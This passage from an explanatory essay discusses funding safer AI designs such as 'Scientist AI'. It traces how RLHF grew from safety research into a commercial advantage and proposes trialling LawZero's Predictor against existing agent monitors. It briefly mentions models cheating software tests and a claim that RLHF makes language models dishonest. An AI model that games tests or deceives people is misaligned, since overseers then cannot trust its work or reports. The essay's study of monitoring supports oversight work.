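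The assumption is prudent for a company already building these systems. But acting on it can also help make it true, because each method that makes today's models safer makes them more useful and competing designs less attractive. In Arthur's terms, safety research becomes one of the advantages the leading design gains with each adoption, just as safety rules written around light-water reactors added to that design's lead.

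Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as safety research and became one of the main reasons language models sold so well. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train it to produce the kind people prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop it in 2017. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from an ordinary model more than 100 times larger, and it used the method to build ChatGPT. Bengio now considers the method a cause of language models' dishonesty.

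Work on alternatives can also strengthen the leading approach. Dalrymple expects frontier labs to use ARIA's free tools as training material, because a proof checker is much harder to cheat than ordinary software tests. Models that write proofs more reliably would benefit everyone, but they would also give the labs a better product.

### Too late, or never tested

A safer design does no good if nobody uses it. Suppose Scientist AI has a 10% chance of working, a 30% chance of being ready in time if it works, and a 20% chance of being adopted by the leading developers if it is ready. These percentages are invented, and nobody has good evidence for any of them, but together they imply a 0.6% chance that the design makes a difference. Spending C$300 million on it would then be worthwhile only if success would prevent more than C$50 billion of harm. People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe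 would easily accept that success would prevent that much, while those who expect only ordinary accidents might find better uses for the money.

The 20% may be the easiest to change. A government could require safety guarantees that only some designs can meet, although ARIA has lost confidence in an agreement on gatekeepers, which suggests that this won't happen soon. Developers could also attach the Predictor to their existing agents to check each action, but they would have to tolerate its false alarms. If it wrongly blocked 1% of harmless actions, it would interrupt 63% of tasks that take 100 actions.

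The case for funding a design proposed as safer anyway is the same as the case for a modest trial of any promising but neglected approach. It is especially strong here because companies have little reason to run the trial themselves, so nobody will test the design if no patron pays.

LawZero could test an early Predictor before the complete system is ready. It could run the Predictor alongside the monitors that companies already use, on the same agents, and compare how many harmful actions each one misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. A good result would give developers a reason to adopt the Predictor before the theory is finished. If the result were poor, Canada and Germany could use it to decide whether to pay the rest of the C$300 million.
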